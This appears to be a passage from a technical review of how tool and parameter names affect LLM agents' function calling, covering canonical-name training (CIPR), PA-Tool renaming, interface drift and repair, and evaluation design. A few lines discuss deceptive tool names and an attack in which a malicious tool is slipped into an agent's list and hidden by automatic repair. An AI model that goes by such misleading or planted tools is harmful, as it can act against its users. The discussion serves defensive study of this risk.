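| Training | Names seen in the test | Unchanged tools | Typos and extra tools | Cheap or fast requested | No preference stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | | | | | |
| Standard | Original | 73.3% | 71.6% | 29.3% | 20.9% |
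| Standard | Canonical | 70.7% | 68.9% | 46.0% | 33.5% |
| Varied | Canonical | 74.0% | 71.5% | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| CIPR | Canonical | 74.9% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 42.3% |
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | | | | | |
| Standard | Original | 84.8% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 60.2% |
| Standard | Canonical | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 52.3% |
| Varied | Canonical | 84.8% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 70.7% |
| CIPR | Canonical | 85.0% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 73.0% |

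CIPR helped the older Qwen2.5 model a great deal when the user asked for a cheap or fast tool. Qwen3.5-4B already followed such requests 84.8% of the time with standard training, and CIPR improved it only when the user stated no preference. That improvement is harder to interpret, because an agent that calls the expensive tool has still done what the user asked.

Most of the benefit came from the altered lists rather than the consistency penalty. Removing the altered lists lowered Qwen2.5's score on explicit requests by 5.5 points, while removing the penalty lowered it by 1.9. When the altered list had only one added tool and no shuffling, the model learned to choose tools by position. It was right 70.8% of the time when the correct tool came first and 16.5% of the time when the costlier tool came first.

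The method also introduced some new errors. In the version with no stated preference, the CIPR-trained Qwen3.5 made no call in 388 more of the 30,012 trials than the model with standard training. It sometimes described the tools and then stopped. Errors in arguments hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the penalty doesn't apply to them.

The clearest result on names comes from WebShop, where renaming "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut AgentLM-7B's reward from 78.9 to 5.5. The researchers then trained a copy to match the original model's behaviour while using canonical names, with the rescoring penalty added. The copy scored 81.0 with canonical names and 76.0 when it saw "find" and "press" directly.

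But the original model already scored 75.7 with canonical names, so the adapter alone prevented most of the drop in score. This is surprising because the same model's score fell to 2.4 with meaningless symbols in PIPE. The two studies set up the task differently, and the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

When the researchers swapped the two names, the trained copy scored zero, as the original model had. Training had helped the copy handle unfamiliar names, but false names still misled it. CIPR therefore keeps using the adapter, which prevents misleading names from reaching the model.

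### Good names or no names

Replacing accurate tool names with neutral, canonical ones lowered accuracy in models that had not been trained for the change. Before Tajdini and colleagues trained the two Qwen models further, canonical names reduced both models' accuracy on unchanged tools by 2.2 points. The loss was larger on RoTBench, where the released Qwen3.5-4B fell from 53.3% to 42.9% on clean tool lists. Canonical names did help on lists with heavily corrupted names, some of which belonged to other tools, raising the same model's score from 32.9% to 43.3%.

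Training reduces this drop in performance, but perhaps not in longer tasks. On τ²-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer over many turns. With ordinary names, Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.0 on the airline tests and 66.7 on the shop tests after standard training, compared with 68.0 and 57.3 after CIPR. The airline tests had only 50 runs, so that difference could be chance, but the model with standard training also scored higher in every altered version. On RoTBench's corrupted lists, this model also did worse with CIPR than with varied training, at 39.7% compared with 49.0%.

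The opposite remedy is to give each tool the name that the model expects. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, show the model a tool's description and ask it 32 times to invent a name. Their software, PA-Tool, then picks the suggestion that has the most close variants among the others. It scores a suggestion $s_i$ as

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\big]$$

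where $d$ counts the single-character edits between two names and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest suggestion. If that is 15 characters, names up to three edits apart count as similar. As with canonical names, software translates the model's calls back to the real ones.

On RoTBench, renaming tools with PA-Tool raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at choosing tools from 58.1% to 68.6%. Calls to tools that didn't exist fell by 80%. But Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse at tasks that needed several tools, falling from 75.1% to 72.6%. Names chosen by two people with software engineering backgrounds often did about as well as PA-Tool's, and so did the model's most frequent suggestions. All the models that Lee and colleagues renamed tools for had eight billion parameters or fewer, and stronger models may gain less.

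Accurate, familiar names are the better choice when a developer writes the tools and uses an ordinary model. Canonical names make more sense for tools written by strangers, because the original names may be wrong or deceptive. The case for them is stronger if the model has trained with canonical names. Neither remedy helps if a tool's description is false, because both depend on it.

### When an interface changes after deployment

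Even well-chosen names may change when providers revise their tools. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, checked 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe. Six involved changes to documentation or parameters of the kind they wanted to test, and three resembled adding a neighbouring tool. They then simulated such changes by renaming or reordering parameters, leaving outdated examples in descriptions, and adding similar tools.

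In a test on 300 dialogues, Qwen3.5-9B lost 0.7 percentage points when only the parameters changed, 1.3 when only the descriptions changed, and 4.7 when a single similar tool was added. These results are compatible with the large losses from renaming in other studies because this test didn't rename the tools themselves. Each dialogue also had only one tool before the similar one was added, so changing the parameters or descriptions could hardly cause the model to choose the wrong tool.

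One remedy requires no training. Software checks each call against the current tool definition and, if the call is invalid, lists the specific errors and prompts the model to correct them. If the model left out the tool's name, the software first prompts it to choose again from the visible tools. On 200 function-calling questions with more severe interface changes, this raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, simply prompting the model again raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 61.0%, so the gain came mainly from the error messages. Some of the gain came from fixing mistakes the model also made with the original interface.

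GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger on these questions, dropped only from 86.5% to 84.0% when the interface changed, and repair brought it back to 86.0%. The checks can't catch a valid call to the wrong tool, which is the more dangerous mistake. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also warn that automatic repair could hide an attack in which someone adds a malicious tool, and they recommend checking where new tools come from.

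### Codes without meaning

Sometimes a developer wants the model to copy a setting exactly, but a meaningful parameter name may lead it to choose its own value. Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026) describes a search experiment in which engineers instructed GPT-4o-mini always to set `top`, the number of results, to 9. The model did so in 68.4% of 1,135 calls. The engineers then replaced `top` with a parameter named `code` and instructed the model to set it to "dinosaur", which the search software translated into the intended settings. The model complied every time.

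The engineers argue that models know what `top` does and try to choose a better value, whereas "dinosaur" gives them nothing to optimise. This is plausible, but the test changed both the parameter's name and its value, replacing a number with a word. The engineers did not try a meaningful code such as "top-k=9", which would have helped to isolate the effect of meaning. They also say the best solution is to keep such settings out of the tool interface.

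Meaningless codes can hurt a model's performance when it has to work with them. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that replacing long random identifiers in tool results with readable names significantly improved Claude's precision at retrieving information. Even simple numbers starting from 0 helped. Since a number like 3 doesn't describe a record, part of the problem must have been that long random strings are hard to copy or tell apart. A meaningless name like "dinosaur" in the search tool is easy to copy.

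### Which naming advice has evidence behind it

Anthropic also tested grouping tools by name, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`. Whether the service's name came first or last made a noticeable difference in its evaluations, but the better order varied between models, so it advises developers to run their own tests. It publishes no figures for this comparison. It used separate test tasks to check that improvements weren't specific to the tasks used for tuning. Its advice to call a parameter `user_id` instead of `user` is sensible, since the longer name shows what kind of value to supply, but it reports no separate test of this change.

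IBM's guidelines for its agent platform state that names in snake_case, with words separated by underscores, "tend to perform best", but give no results to support this. Developers can reasonably follow the advice for consistency, but have no good reason to expect it to make an agent more accurate.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends tool names of 1 to 128 characters made of unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Model Context Protocol's *Specify format for tool names*, the proposal behind these rules, aims to make names work across different applications and explicitly allows machine-generated names. The rules don't require a name to describe its tool accurately, so `function_01` and even a misleading name are as valid as `get_order_total`.

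A tool name that follows the specification may still be rejected. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that OpenAI's service rejected names that contained dots or were longer than 64 characters. Adding a server's name to prevent collisions uses some of those characters. In the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), tool names also appear in request headers, so an adapter that hides names from the model must restore the real name there too.

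A draft of the protocol also recommends that servers always list tools in the same order, which lets applications reuse stored copies of the list. This saves money, but it could hide a model's tendency to choose tools by position. Developers need to shuffle the list in their tests to detect this tendency.

### Approaching an unfamiliar API

No study has tested a complete procedure for agents using an unfamiliar API (the set of functions that a library or service offers to other programs), but the evidence suggests some steps. The agent should start with the documentation and the full list of functions for the installed version, because searching for names it expects can miss functions it needs. For each function it plans to use, it should read the description, the parameter types and units, and the code if available. It should copy the exact names into its working notes, since models often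 use names they remember instead.

If a name and its description conflict, the agent shouldn't assume the description is right. It can look for an example or a test, or make a trial call with a known answer. For `get_order_total`, it could use a test order containing items at €10 and €20 and check that the result is 30. Some parameters need more than one call. If `include_tax` has no description, for example, the agent should try both values on an order that includes tax.

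An agent should begin its trial calls with functions that only read data, preferably on a test account. It can't identify these functions from their names alone, as the disagreement over `pay(hours, rate)` showed. Model Context Protocol tools can carry annotations that mark them as destructive, but the protocol's specification requires applications to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The surrounding software should therefore limit what a trial call can do, for example by withholding permission to spend money. If the agent can't safely find out what a function does, it should ask the user.

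### Adding a renamed condition to an evaluation

Evaluators can measure how much an agent depends on names by running the same tasks with canonical names, near-synonyms and swapped names. The software that translates the agent's calls back to the real names must also replace those names wherever they appear in descriptions, examples and error messages, or the agent will receive contradictory instructions.

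Evaluators need to check the scoring software too. Tajdini and colleagues found that after they added a tool, the standard checker for their benchmark could reject a correct call because it compared some calls with the first tool on the list. Evaluators should also count calls to old names, which produce an error, separately from valid calls to the wrong tool.

Small tests can miss important effects. Accuracy on Zhou and colleagues' 199 unaltered tasks had a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, compared with at most 2 points for the 2,501 questions in the CIPR study. Using the same tasks in every condition makes comparisons more precise, and repeated runs show how much results vary by chance. Zhou and colleagues also linked each kind of change to a real bug report or published study. Evaluators can do the same by taking new names from their own tools' changelogs, so that the tests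 resemble the changes their agents will face.
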